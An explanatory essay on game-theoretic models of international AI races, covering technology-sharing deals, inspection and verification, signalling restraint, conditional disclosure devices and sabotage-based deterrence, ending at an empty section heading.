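Reputation can run into the same problem as instalments. If everyone knows which demand will be the last, the leader will then have no reputation to protect and does better to pay. The same is then true of the demand before it, and so on back to the first. Economists call this the chain-store paradox. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that reputation can still deter demands if rivals see even a small chance that the leader would refuse no matter what.

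Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argues that the usual presumption against giving in to a rival is far too strong. Refusing also uses up resources, and a leader that exhausts itself racing one rival may be unable to hold off the next. A reputation for refusing is worth even less in a race for a decisive technology, since there may be no later rivals to deter.

Alternatively, the leader could pay the laggard to dismantle its programme, for example by selling its computers and closing its laboratories. If this raises the cost of returning to the race from 20 to 40, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 40 = 0, and a laggard that has already received 30 gains nothing by starting again. It also can no longer demand more by threatening to race.

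Dismantling works less well if the laggard's assets are mostly knowledge, because its researchers will remember what they learned. It also doesn't discourage new entrants, and could help them if the equipment is for sale. Whichever side acts first has to trust the other. The leader might not pay once the laggard has dismantled and is no longer a threat, and the laggard might not finish dismantling once it has been paid.

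## When does sharing technology work where payment fails?

A leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race gets further ahead over time, until it has no reason to keep paying. If the leader shares technology instead, the laggard advances too, and the gap can stay the same. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, shows that a promise to share technology can therefore be credible where a promise of money would not be. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and there seems to be no later version.

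### How the model works

Two states build up stocks of knowledge, one discovery at a time. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. One of the discoveries ahead will be transformative AI, and the first state to reach this breakthrough wins and the race ends. Neither state knows how far away it is, but each discovery that is new to both states has a fixed chance of being the breakthrough.

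A laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can win, because the leader has already made the earlier discoveries and none of them was the breakthrough.

Research can also cause a failure, which hurts both states no matter which one caused it. In the model, a state takes this risk in every period in which it does research. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, for example, stock-trading algorithms briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars, and the harm spread beyond those responsible.

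Each discovery brings a benefit in every later period. The leader gets the whole benefit if only it has the discovery, and the two states get half each if both have it. Both keep these benefits after the race ends. The winner also gets another benefit in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

Stafford and Trager's main numerical example uses these values:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
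| Weight on the next period relative to this one | δ | 0.95 |
| Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | ν | 0.4 |
| Chance that a new discovery is the breakthrough | θ | 0.1 |
| Expected loss to each state from one state's failures, per period of research | λφ | 0.25 |
| Benefit of each discovery, per period | α | 0.9 |
| Benefit of winning, per period | τ | 1 |
| Cost of losing, per period | κ | 4 |

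At the end of each period, the leading state can share as much of its extra knowledge as it likes. The laggard can use this knowledge without risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

### The deal

The laggard agrees to do no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery other than the breakthrough, it gives the laggard one older discovery that the laggard lacks. After the breakthrough, the leader shares nothing. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share when the deal requires it, the deal ends permanently and both states do whatever they would have done without it.

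Suppose the leader has made 12 discoveries and the laggard 10. When the leader makes its thirteenth, it shares its eleventh. If it keeps sharing this way, the laggard will still be two behind after a hundred more discoveries.

When the leader shares its knowledge and the laggard agrees not to race, the laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Both also avoid the failures that the laggard's research would have caused. On average, each state's knowledge grows about as fast as it would if both did research, because a racing laggard would mostly rediscover what the leader already knows.

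The leader's promise to share is credible because the leader faces the same choice after each discovery. If sharing is worthwhile at a gap of two, it will be worthwhile after the next discovery, because the gap will again be two and the laggard could still return to the race with the same chance of winning. If the leader paid money instead, the gap would have grown to three.

The deal also depends on neither state knowing when the race will end. The chance that the next discovery is the breakthrough never changes, so the leader can't tell which transfer will be the last. If both states could see the breakthrough coming, the deal could unravel, as a deal with a fixed number of cash instalments does.

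### When the laggard is hopeless

Stafford and Trager find that a race becomes easier to avoid as the gap between rivals grows, but only if ordinary discoveries aren't too valuable. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect.

A laggard so far behind that it will never win may still do research for the sake of ordinary discoveries. Each one is worth α/2 per period to it, because the leader has it too. The laggard keeps going if

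ν × (α/2) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 + λφ.

The left side is the average value of a period's research, and the right side is its cost, including the laggard's share of the harm from its own failures. If every parameter except α takes its value from the table, the laggard keeps going when α is above about 0.33. Below that, it quits even without a deal, so the leader has no reason to share anything.

If α is a little higher, the laggard would race however far behind it is, but the leader may still be willing to share to avoid the laggard's failures. With the same values, the leader will share with a hopeless laggard as long as α is below 0.5. Above 0.5, it would rather keep its discoveries to itself and accept the failures. If the gap is very large, the states then race until one reaches the breakthrough.

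### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In the main example, α is 0.9, so a large gap can't prevent a race. A deal is possible only if the gap is in a middle range, a result Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

Each time the leader shares a discovery, it loses half of the discovery's benefit, or 0.45 in every later period. If each period counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, a benefit of 1 in every later period is worth 19 today, so the leader gives up 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 each time it shares. If it refuses, it keeps this amount and starts a race with its lead one step larger.

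The leader therefore shares only if avoiding the race is worth more to it than 8.55. At a gap of one, avoiding the race is worth 11.7, because the laggard would have a good chance of overtaking. It is worth 9.3 at a gap of two and 8.1 at a gap of three, so the leader shares at gaps of one and two but not at three.

The laggard has the opposite preferences. The closer it is, the more it gives up by not racing. The rules of the model give these values for keeping the deal, compared with breaking it, over all future periods:

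| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 12% | +7.8 | −1.2 |

Both sides gain from sharing only at a gap of two. At a gap of one the laggard would race, and at three or more the leader would stop sharing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader also makes a concession only to a rival close enough to matter, but the concession is to slow down rather than share technology.

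When the gap is two, the leader gains only 0.8 from a decision with more than 8 at stake on each side, so a modest error in estimating the laggard's chances could reverse it.

### Why high stakes can help

Now suppose that the harm from losing is only 1 per period instead of 4. Each side then has less to fear from the other winning. The laggard would accept the deal even at a gap of one, but the leader would refuse it at every gap. At a gap of one, for example, avoiding a race is worth only 7.4 to the leader, less than the 8.55 it gives up by sharing.

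This is surprising because high stakes usually make a race harder to stop, since the laggard demands more to drop out. Here they also give the leader a stronger reason to keep its promise, which it lacked when the loss from losing the race was only 1.

Higher stakes don't help without limit, however. With the other values unchanged, the deal works at each gap only if the cost of losing is between two limits:

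| Gap | The leader shares if losing costs at least | The laggard stays out if losing costs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 24 |

As the stakes rise, the gap between the two states at which a deal works becomes larger. If the penalty for losing is 10, states two steps apart will race, but states three or four steps apart can reach a deal. If the penalty is 2.5, no gap works, because the laggard would race at a gap of one and the leader would refuse to share at two or more.

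The narrow range at a gap of one may exist only because knowledge in the model comes in whole steps. Stafford and Trager suspect that if knowledge were continuous, a laggard close enough to the leader would always refuse.

Four conditions are together sufficient for the Goldilocks effect. Discoveries must come quickly enough, each must have a low enough chance of being the breakthrough, the stakes must be high enough, and the benefit of ordinary discoveries must be in a middle range. If that benefit is too high, both sides are so tempted to break the deal that it fails whatever the gap between them. These conditions rest partly on proof and partly on computing many numerical cases.

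### When technology works and money doesn't

Stafford and Trager also consider a leader who pays the laggard money instead of sharing technology. They find that some races can be stopped by either method, some only by sharing technology, and some only by payment.

Sharing technology has an advantage over payment when the laggard would quit on its own if it fell far enough behind. Suppose it would quit at a gap of five and the gap is now two. Under a money deal, each of the leader's discoveries widens the gap, and after three of them the leader can stop paying. Both sides can foresee this, so the deal can unravel from the last payment backward, as a fixed series of instalments can.

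This damages the deal more when discoveries come quickly. Suppose one more discovery by the leader would leave the laggard hopelessly behind. If the leader has a 90% chance of a discovery each period, the laggard can expect only about one more payment. If the chance is 5%, it can expect about 20, which may be enough to keep it out of the race.

A technology deal avoids this problem because the gap never reaches five. Fast progress doesn't weaken the deal as long as each discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, because the laggard can then expect to keep receiving technology for a long time. Technology therefore has the greatest advantage over money when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off.

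In some cases the leader also pays the laggard to stay out of the race for a while and then stops paying, even though the laggard will then race until the end. A technology deal could have kept the laggard out permanently.

### When money works and technology doesn't

In the main example, money can be the better choice. The leader won't share technology when the gap is three or more. But suppose it could pay the laggard 3 at the end of every period in which the laggard did no research.

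A laggard with no chance of winning would expect to earn 3.42 per period from ordinary discoveries if it raced, or 2.17 after subtracting 1 for the research and 0.25 for its own failures. Its research would cost the leader 3.67, because the leader would lose exclusive use of the same discoveries and suffer from the laggard's failures. A payment of 3 therefore leaves both better off. The same payment works at a gap of three, where the laggard still has some chance of winning.

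The leader keeps its promise to pay because each payment is small. It saves 3 by skipping a payment, but 8.55 by withholding a discovery. A discovery can't be divided into instalments in the model, and once the leader has shared it, the laggard can use it forever.

Money also has an advantage over technology sharing if the deal collapses unexpectedly. A new government in the laggard country might decide to race whatever the terms. After ten years of receiving money, the laggard would probably be far behind, whereas ten years of shared technology would have kept it as close as it was at the start. The constant gap makes the leader's promise credible, but it also means that a race after the deal collapses would be as dangerous as one at the start.

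A leader could instead let the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, for example through an online service. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, treat access as a separate approach from sharing resources or profits. In this model, access is closer to money than to technology, because the laggard gets the benefit of a discovery but doesn't learn how to make the next one, so the gap in knowledge still grows. The leader can also cut off access once the laggard is no longer a threat.

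### If one side can cheat in secret

In the basic model, both states see everything. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions.

In one case, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. The laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology, so it never falls further behind than it was when the deal began. It gets no benefit from its secret discoveries until it uses them openly, and a failure would reveal the research.

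Some laggards would cheat under these conditions, and a leader that expects this won't agree to the deal. But others would keep their word even with nobody checking. Secret research costs money, and the laggard receives the leader's ordinary discoveries whether or not it cheats. Its only reason to cheat is the chance of reaching the breakthrough first, which may not be worth the expense if the breakthrough is far off or if failures are likely or very harmful. In some cases, the laggard wouldn't cheat even if secret research carried no risk of failure, and so no risk of being caught.

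In the other extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so it can't tell when the leader owes it something. The leader instead shares one discovery on each of several fixed dates, and the gap changes with the leader's luck. Suppose the gap is two discoveries, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and a transfer is due every three periods. There is only a 1% chance that the leader discovers nothing for nine periods, but if that happens, it will have nothing left to share on the third date. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends and the race restarts.

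Such a schedule can still work if the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon and both the pace of discovery and the benefit of each discovery are moderate. Stafford and Trager also argue that the leader gains little from hiding discoveries, because it can't sell products based on them and the laggard has already accepted that the leader will win.

Secrecy would be a bigger problem if the leader had promised to share everything. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that each country could develop a better system in secret and share an inferior one, which is why they propose a joint laboratory. Under Stafford and Trager's deal, the laggard expects to receive older technology, so it only needs to know that the leader is keeping to the schedule.

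Neither extension covers the case where both sides can cheat. A laggard that suspected the leader of withholding discoveries might start secret research as insurance, and a leader that suspected secret research might start withholding discoveries.

### What counts as one discovery?

In the model, both states agree on what a discovery is and how many each has. Real research doesn't come in equal units, so a leader could technically comply with a deal by sharing ten minor results and withholding the important one.

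Stafford and Trager leave this problem to future work but suggest two rules. The leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or the two sides could agree on a list of milestones for the leader to disclose on a schedule. A date is easier to check because nobody has to judge the importance of each result. But a cutoff date fixes only how far behind the laggard is in time. If the leader's progress speeds up, a one-year lag will cover more and more discoveries, and the laggard's threat will weaken.

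The threat could also weaken because the laggard has stopped doing research. In the model, a laggard that has been idle for 20 periods is as likely to make a discovery as one that never stopped. A real laboratory that had been idle that long would have lost most of its researchers. The laggard might then be unable to race, even with the same knowledge on paper. If so, the leader could stop sharing, just as it could stop paying under a money deal.

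One remedy is to let the laggard do related research that doesn't bring it too close to the breakthrough. Stafford and Trager note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly lets states without nuclear weapons do civilian nuclear research. This would keep the laggard's research teams together, but it would also make secret research easier to hide.

Shared technology could also make the laggard faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the laggard's own research grows with its capability. If so, sharing would add to the laggard's knowledge and also raise its chance of making further discoveries. The leader might then need to share less than one discovery for each new one to keep the laggard's threat at the same level.

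### Can the leader share useful knowledge and keep back what is dangerous?

Stafford and Trager's mathematical model has only one kind of technology, although they describe their deal as one in which the laggard gives up one kind and receives another. Each discovery in the model builds on the one before, so every transfer brings the laggard a step closer to the breakthrough. The leader stays safe only because it advances a step at the same time.

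The model therefore depends less on separating safe knowledge from dangerous knowledge than the description suggests. But it assumes that no discovery before the breakthrough is dangerous in the laggard's hands. If the eleventh discovery were a powerful cyberweapon, the leader might refuse to share it even after making the thirteenth.

Even safety research, which seems the natural thing to share, may be hard to separate from capabilities research. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) warns that some safety measures may involve advancing capabilities and others may require advanced capabilities to work. A leader that shared such measures would give up part of its lead.

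Explaining complex technology can also reveal more than the leader intends. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws this lesson from nuclear safety, where sharing more complex technologies required close cooperation and high trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Rivals may therefore find it hardest to share the technologies that would help the laggard most.

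The leader also can't take back knowledge it has shared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as one of the main criticisms of using the IAEA as a model for AI that software is intangible, while nuclear material is physical. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that catches the laggard cheating can withhold the next discovery, but the laggard keeps the earlier ones.

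### When sharing safety research backfires

This model leaves out the choice between speed and safety that Emery-Xu and colleagues study. Research has a fixed chance of causing a failure, so the danger falls only if one side does less research. Stafford and Trager expect that a deal would also reduce the pressure to cut corners, since the leader would no longer have a rival close behind it, but they don't model this.

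Stafford and colleagues find in their separate model of when states deploy risky technologies that safety knowledge can increase the danger. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had been avoiding it may start to use it. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In one example, one state is ahead, enmity is fairly low (0.3), and deploying a weaker version of the technology than a state is able to build carries a 5% risk of disaster. The states' choices in the safest equilibrium depend on how risky the powerful version is.

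- If it is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and if they draw level they deploy only the weaker version.
- If it is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits, but both deploy the powerful version if they draw level.
- If it is below about 17%, both deploy the powerful version at every stage.

Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use the powerful version immediately, which would raise the overall chance of disaster. If research cut the risk to almost nothing, everyone would be safer even with both states doing this.

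When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using the powerful version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. The paper suggests that in some situations researchers should wait to share their results until those results would substantially reduce the risk, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states choose it instead. A leader that gave a cautious laggard a steady series of small safety improvements to keep it from racing would do the opposite.

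The assumption that shared technology never fails is also doubtful, because the leader may have tested a system on networks and with trained staff that the laggard lacks.

### More than two states

If there were several laggards, the leader would have to make a deal with each of them or let some continue to race. Sharing a discovery with a second laggard takes little extra work, but the leader would benefit less from the discovery once three states had it. A laggard could also pass on what it received to a state that had promised nothing.

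The best gap might also differ for each laggard. In the main example, the leader would share with a state two steps behind and refuse one three steps behind. The excluded state would then race, and its failures would hurt the other two.

A third state also makes it harder to say which gaps are safe. In the three-state version of Stafford and colleagues' model of risky deployment, one leader with two laggards is safest if enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is ineffective. If enmity is high and the laggards' technology works well, a three-way tie is safest. Between these conditions, two leaders with one laggard can be safer than both of those arrangements.

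States outside the deal may also have different interests from the two competitors. Stafford and Trager count only the gains and losses of those two. They point out that a complete ban on some research might be better for everyone else if the technology is very dangerous, and that a deal that slows a very useful technology could leave the rest of the world worse off.

### Conceding the final prize

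In this deal, the laggard agrees to let the leader win the race. It accepts a loss of 4 in every period after the breakthrough in return for a growing share of ordinary technology before it. The leader's promise covers only the time before the breakthrough, and the model doesn't limit what the leader can do afterwards.

The model treats this loss as fixed and known. It also assumes that the laggard keeps the benefits of its ordinary knowledge after the race ends. If the winner could take these benefits away or make them worthless, the laggard would have less reason to accept the deal. In the main example, if the laggard also feared a loss of 8 per period from losing the race, it would race unless it were at least three steps behind.

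The two sides may also disagree about how bad losing would be. Suppose the laggard put the harm from losing at 8 and the leader put it at only 4. No gap would satisfy both, because the laggard would stay out only if the gap were 3 or more, and the leader would share only if it were 2 or less.

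## What would make both sides keep the agreement?

In any of these deals, the laggard promises to stay out of the race and the leader promises not to abuse its victory. The leader needs a way to check that the laggard isn't racing in secret. Once the leader has won, it can break its promise openly, because the laggard may be unable to do anything about it.

### How much inspection is enough?

Inspectors in the laggard's laboratories could uncover secret research. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom accept such inspections, even though arms control would save them the cost of arming, because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war.

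In the model, one side can try to arm and the other can inspect it. Each attempt to arm has a cost and a small chance of success. Inspection makes it easier to catch a failed attempt before the arming side tries again, but may also improve the inspector's prospects in a war or arms race. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspector would rather attack.

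Suppose the leader inspects the laggard, and the two share a benefit of 1 a year. Each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. A war now would leave the leader with 5 and the laggard with 3, and destroy the other 2. Each year the laggard tries to arm, it loses 0.18 and has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it succeeded, it could demand 9.

The most the leader can offer is the 2 that peace saves, which makes the deal worth 5 to each side. If the leader would detect 37.5% of failed attempts, a laggard that cheats has a 20% chance of getting 9, a 30% chance of being caught and left with 3, and a 50% chance of keeping its 5 unnoticed. Cheating is then worth

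0.9 × (0.2 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 5) − 0.18 = 4.5,

the same as the 0.9 × 5 it gets by keeping the deal. If spies and satellites can detect more than 37.5%, the leader doesn't need inspectors at all.

If they can't, the laggard has to admit inspectors, whose findings could help the leader attack. The laggard could expect 3.6 from expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so the agreement must give it at least that much. The years after this one are worth 9 in total, which leaves at most 5.4 for the leader, equivalent to 6 next year. If inspection would let the leader gain more than 6 by attacking next year, no division satisfies both sides.

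The table's figures depend on two assumptions: the leader would detect 10% of failed attempts without inspectors, and inspection would lower the laggard's prospects in a war by as much as it raises the leader's.

| Leader's gain in a war from each extra 10 points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the laggard can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 60% |
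| 0.4 | 65% | 35% |

Any level between 47% and 60% works in the second row, but no level works in the third. The lower limit rises because a leader with better prospects in a war also demands a larger share in a peaceful settlement, which gives the laggard more to gain by arming.

In the first row, inspection reveals nothing militarily useful, and Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible in this case, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect inspection, the leader can respond as soon as the laggard cheats, so the deal leaves neither side more exposed than it would be without one.

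How much inspection would work depends on the technology and on where the laggard keeps its other secrets. Warships take years to build in open dockyards, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspectors. A cyberweapon is small and looks like ordinary software, so inspectors would have to search more places more closely. They would also learn more of the laggard's other secrets if the work took place on military bases than if civilian firms did it.

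### A treaty that fitted and one that didn't

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 fell within the range. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of missiles with mobile launchers that satellites could miss. In the first round of talks, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and industrial processes.

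In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one production site. It had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there. Some violations could still have gone unnoticed, but both sides judged the arrangement good enough.

Iraq in the 1990s had no such range. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to enter them, but he also lived there. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

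These cases show that officials worried about what inspectors would learn, but not how often that worry was the main reason for failure. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The races were therefore important, but other disputes could also have prevented agreement in many of them.

A weaker party may find inspection especially dangerous. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, suggests that monitoring is harder to combine with security when forces are relatively small. In a technology race, inspectors would also learn how large the gap is. A laggard that receives 30 because the leader thinks it is close behind could lose the payment if inspectors found it was far behind.

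The comparison with arms control has limits, according to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks. Some Cold War agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A side that expects winning the AI race to bring a lasting monopoly may have no similar reason for restraint.

### Can a winner promise restraint in advance?

Inspectors can't check today what the leader will do after it wins. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure a rival that fears AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way everywhere indefinitely. The paper adapts models by Robert Powell and by James Fearon. Fearon's 1997 work on signalling is about how a state can show that it is willing to fight, whereas the leader here wants to show that it won't fight.

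Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. The leader first sends a signal, and the laggard then either attacks at once or waits. If the laggard waits, the leader gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

For example, suppose a war lowers each side's payoff by 20, and domination by the leader lowers the laggard's by 100. An aggressive leader gains 50 from domination, and a restrained one gains nothing. Without a useful signal, the laggard attacks if it thinks the leader is more than 20% likely to be aggressive.

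Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal.

- **Sunk costs** are costs the leader pays now, whatever it does later. A restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war, and an aggressive one would pay up to 70, because it also wants to survive long enough to dominate. The laggard therefore learns nothing from the payment.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later but also don't depend on what the leader does. They fail for the same reason.
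- **Tying hands** means arranging a penalty that the leader pays only if it abuses its victory. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive leader does better to hold back, so the laggard no longer needs to know which kind it faces.
- **Reducible costs** are costs the leader pays now and recovers if it shows restraint. A deposit of at least 50 has the same effect as the penalty.

Sunk costs fail here because the aggressive leader gains more from being believed. A leader that is barely ahead also gains more from being believed when it exaggerates its lead.

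Tying hands works in theory, but the penalty for breaking the promise must still be large enough to deter the leader after it has won. If AI made domination worth 5,000 instead of 50, a penalty of 50 would be trivial. The usual penalty is damage to a government's reputation, which may shrink when a larger penalty is needed. Voters may not punish their government for breaking its word to an adversary, and other states may no longer be able to. Patell and Guest therefore consider reducible costs, which put something material at stake, more promising, but they doubt that any government would agree to a large enough deposit today.

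The leader's intentions may also change, through an election or because more power becomes available to it. The paper's formal version of this problem wrongly assumes that a leader that turns aggressive will always dominate the laggard, even when the penalty is large enough to deter it. The worry still applies if a later government values domination more than the people who set the penalty expected. But uncertainty about leadership transitions or social unrest can also make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

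A stronger approach would remove the leader's ability to dominate, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help it do so. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably. The weaker rival would also need to know that the leader had no hidden systems without this restriction, and that the restricted systems wouldn't invent weapons the leader could use without their help or help build unrestricted successors.

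Weaker measures may be enough if the laggard already doubts that the leader will dominate it. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would be the one to get it, and a 60% chance that the leader would then abuse it. The combined chance of domination is 25%, and the laggard attacks. If diplomacy and new legal limits on the use of force lowered the chance of abuse to 45%, the combined chance would fall to 19% and the laggard would wait. Patell and Guest recommend combining such measures for this reason. Some could backfire, since new rules for AI weapons might lead the laggard to think that such weapons are close.

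### Which device prevents which breach?

Each device for enforcing a deal deals with a different kind of cheating, and most leave the other side exposed.

| Device | Breach it makes less likely | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | The laggard takes the whole transfer and then races | The leader stops delivering once the laggard is too far behind |
| Escrow | The laggard is paid and races, or stops and isn't paid | The holder takes sides, or the winner seizes the deposit |
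| Shared ownership | The winner keeps all the benefits | The winner ignores the laggard's stake |
| Assets held by the other side | The winner attacks or dominates the laggard | The holder takes the assets without cause |
| Third-party inspectors | The laggard races in secret | One side plants spies among them |
| Revocable access | The laggard uses the transfer to race | The leader cuts off access after it wins |

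Staged delivery limits what either side can lose at once, but it can break down if both know which stage is the last. With escrow, the leader in the opening example would deposit 30 with a third party, which would pay it to the laggard after several years of restraint. When the gap is small, a laggard that races gives up 30 for an expected 20, and the leader can't take the money back once it has pulled ahead. Escrow still requires inspection, because the third party has to know whether the laggard has stopped racing.

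Shared ownership gives the laggard a reason to want the leader to win, but it deters racing more strongly if the laggard loses its share by racing. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the laggard has a 40% chance of winning a race that would cost it 20. If it owns 30% of the prize and would lose that share by racing, it stays out, because 30 is more than the 20 it expects from the race. If it keeps its share even when it races, racing is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 − 20 = 38, so it races. It would then need a 50% share to stay out, which would leave the leader with 50, less than the 60 it expects without a deal.

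Assets held by the other side can serve as the deposit in Patell and Guest's model. An ordinary deposit must eventually be returned, and an aggressive leader could wait for the refund before attacking. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips would then be at risk indefinitely while still in use. To take them back by force while attacking its rival, the United States would have to strike two targets at once, and the host might destroy the chips first.

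The deposit also has to keep its value in a much richer world. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, which AI wouldn't make more abundant. If these objects also mean more to their owner than to the holder, the holder has less reason to falsely claim a breach and keep them.

A penalty can also take effect without a new decision to punish. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a participant could report a serious violation to the United Nations Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful offender to block, but a false report can also trigger it.

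Third-party inspectors could in principle avoid the problem with inspection by reporting only whether the laggard had complied. Both sides would have to trust them to report violations and keep everything else secret. In Iraq, the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors to gather intelligence, so handing inspection to an international body wasn't enough to ensure that secrecy.

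### What if the leader can revoke the transfer after it wins?

Access to an online AI service is easier to take back than money or knowledge. This protects the leader during the race, because the leader can cut off a laggard that cheats. After the race, however, the leader can also cut off a laggard that has kept the agreement.

Suppose the leader offers the laggard access worth 30 in total, 10 before the leader wins and 20 afterwards. If the laggard expects to lose access as soon as the leader wins, it counts only the first 10. When the gap between them is small, racing is worth 20 to the laggard, so it rejects an offer that would be worth more than racing if the leader's promise were credible.

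The laggard may also have closed its own data centres and built its economy around the leader's service. If losing access would then reduce its payoff by 15, the offer is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and the laggard would be worse off than if it had never received anything. The leader could threaten to cut access to demand further concessions.

Promising the laggard more benefits after victory doesn't help, because the laggard has no reason to expect them. The leader could provide benefits worth at least 20 before it wins, but this may help the laggard race. Alternatively, the leader could give up control of the switch when it wins, for example by leaving a working copy of the system with a third country that must release it to the laggard. That country would need to be strong enough to resist the winner.

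### Releasing a secret only to a party that is bound

Some deals fail because one side would have to reveal a secret before it knew how the other would use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries bargaining over territory. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong. Inspectors could confirm its strength, but they would also learn which of two locations was its weak point.

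The first country won't attack without knowing where to strike. If striking the right location gains it 10 and striking the wrong one loses it 15, a guess with even odds loses 2.5 on average. After an inspection it would know the right location, so the second country, if strong, refuses to let inspectors in. If the first country thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers too little and the two go to war.

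DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with devices that act for each side and can read one another. A device releases its owner's secrets only if the other side's device is bound to keep the agreement, including any promise not to exploit those secrets. If one side submits a different device, the other devices withhold their owners' secrets from that side and punish it.

Such devices can provably support any possible outcome in which each side, knowing its own secrets, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others punished it and disclosed nothing to it. These outcomes include efficient ones, where no side could do better without another doing worse. Without conditional disclosure, the agreement would also have to give no side a reason to lie about its private information, which can rule out the efficient outcomes.

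The method could help a leader whose evidence reveals too much. In an earlier example, the laggard learned enough from proof of a large gap to make racing worthwhile. Suppose the laggard thinks a large gap and a small gap are equally likely, and first binds itself not to race if the leader proves that the gap is large. It then races only when the gap is small, and the leaked methods do no harm because it can't use them to race. Both sides therefore gain as much as they would from evidence that revealed no methods.

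The proof requires commitments that nobody can break, devices that each side can read, and disclosures that can't be false. Both sides must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of secret is, and in general they need a shared source of random signals. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities. A rival can't read a government's future decisions the way it could read a program's code, though secure computing might supply part of the disclosure.

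Even with all of this, the result doesn't determine which agreement the two sides would choose. Many are possible, some much better for one side than for the other, so they could still fail to agree. Recognising an acceptable device is also difficult, because the simplest version accepts only one exact counterpart and would reject another that behaved identically but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe computer programs that avoid this problem, but the resulting equilibrium holds only approximately.

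### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

A laggard that doesn't trust the leader's promises could instead keep the ability to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state seems about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. Because every state expects this, none tries to gain dominance.

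This threat takes effect before the leader becomes too strong to punish, unlike a deposit or a penalty that takes effect after victory. It also limits the leader, whereas in most deals the laggard agrees to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states are already approaching such a situation. They propose that states make it more stable by saying in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see into them.

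The main objection is that the threat of sabotage works only while projects are visible and vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Security would have to stop terrorists from stealing an AI system while still letting rival states watch and damage the project. A leader that learned to train powerful systems in small, hidden facilities would escape the threat. A rival that suspected this might strike early, and that sabotage could lead to the war a deal was meant to prevent.

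## What happened when states revealed strength or traded aid for restraint?

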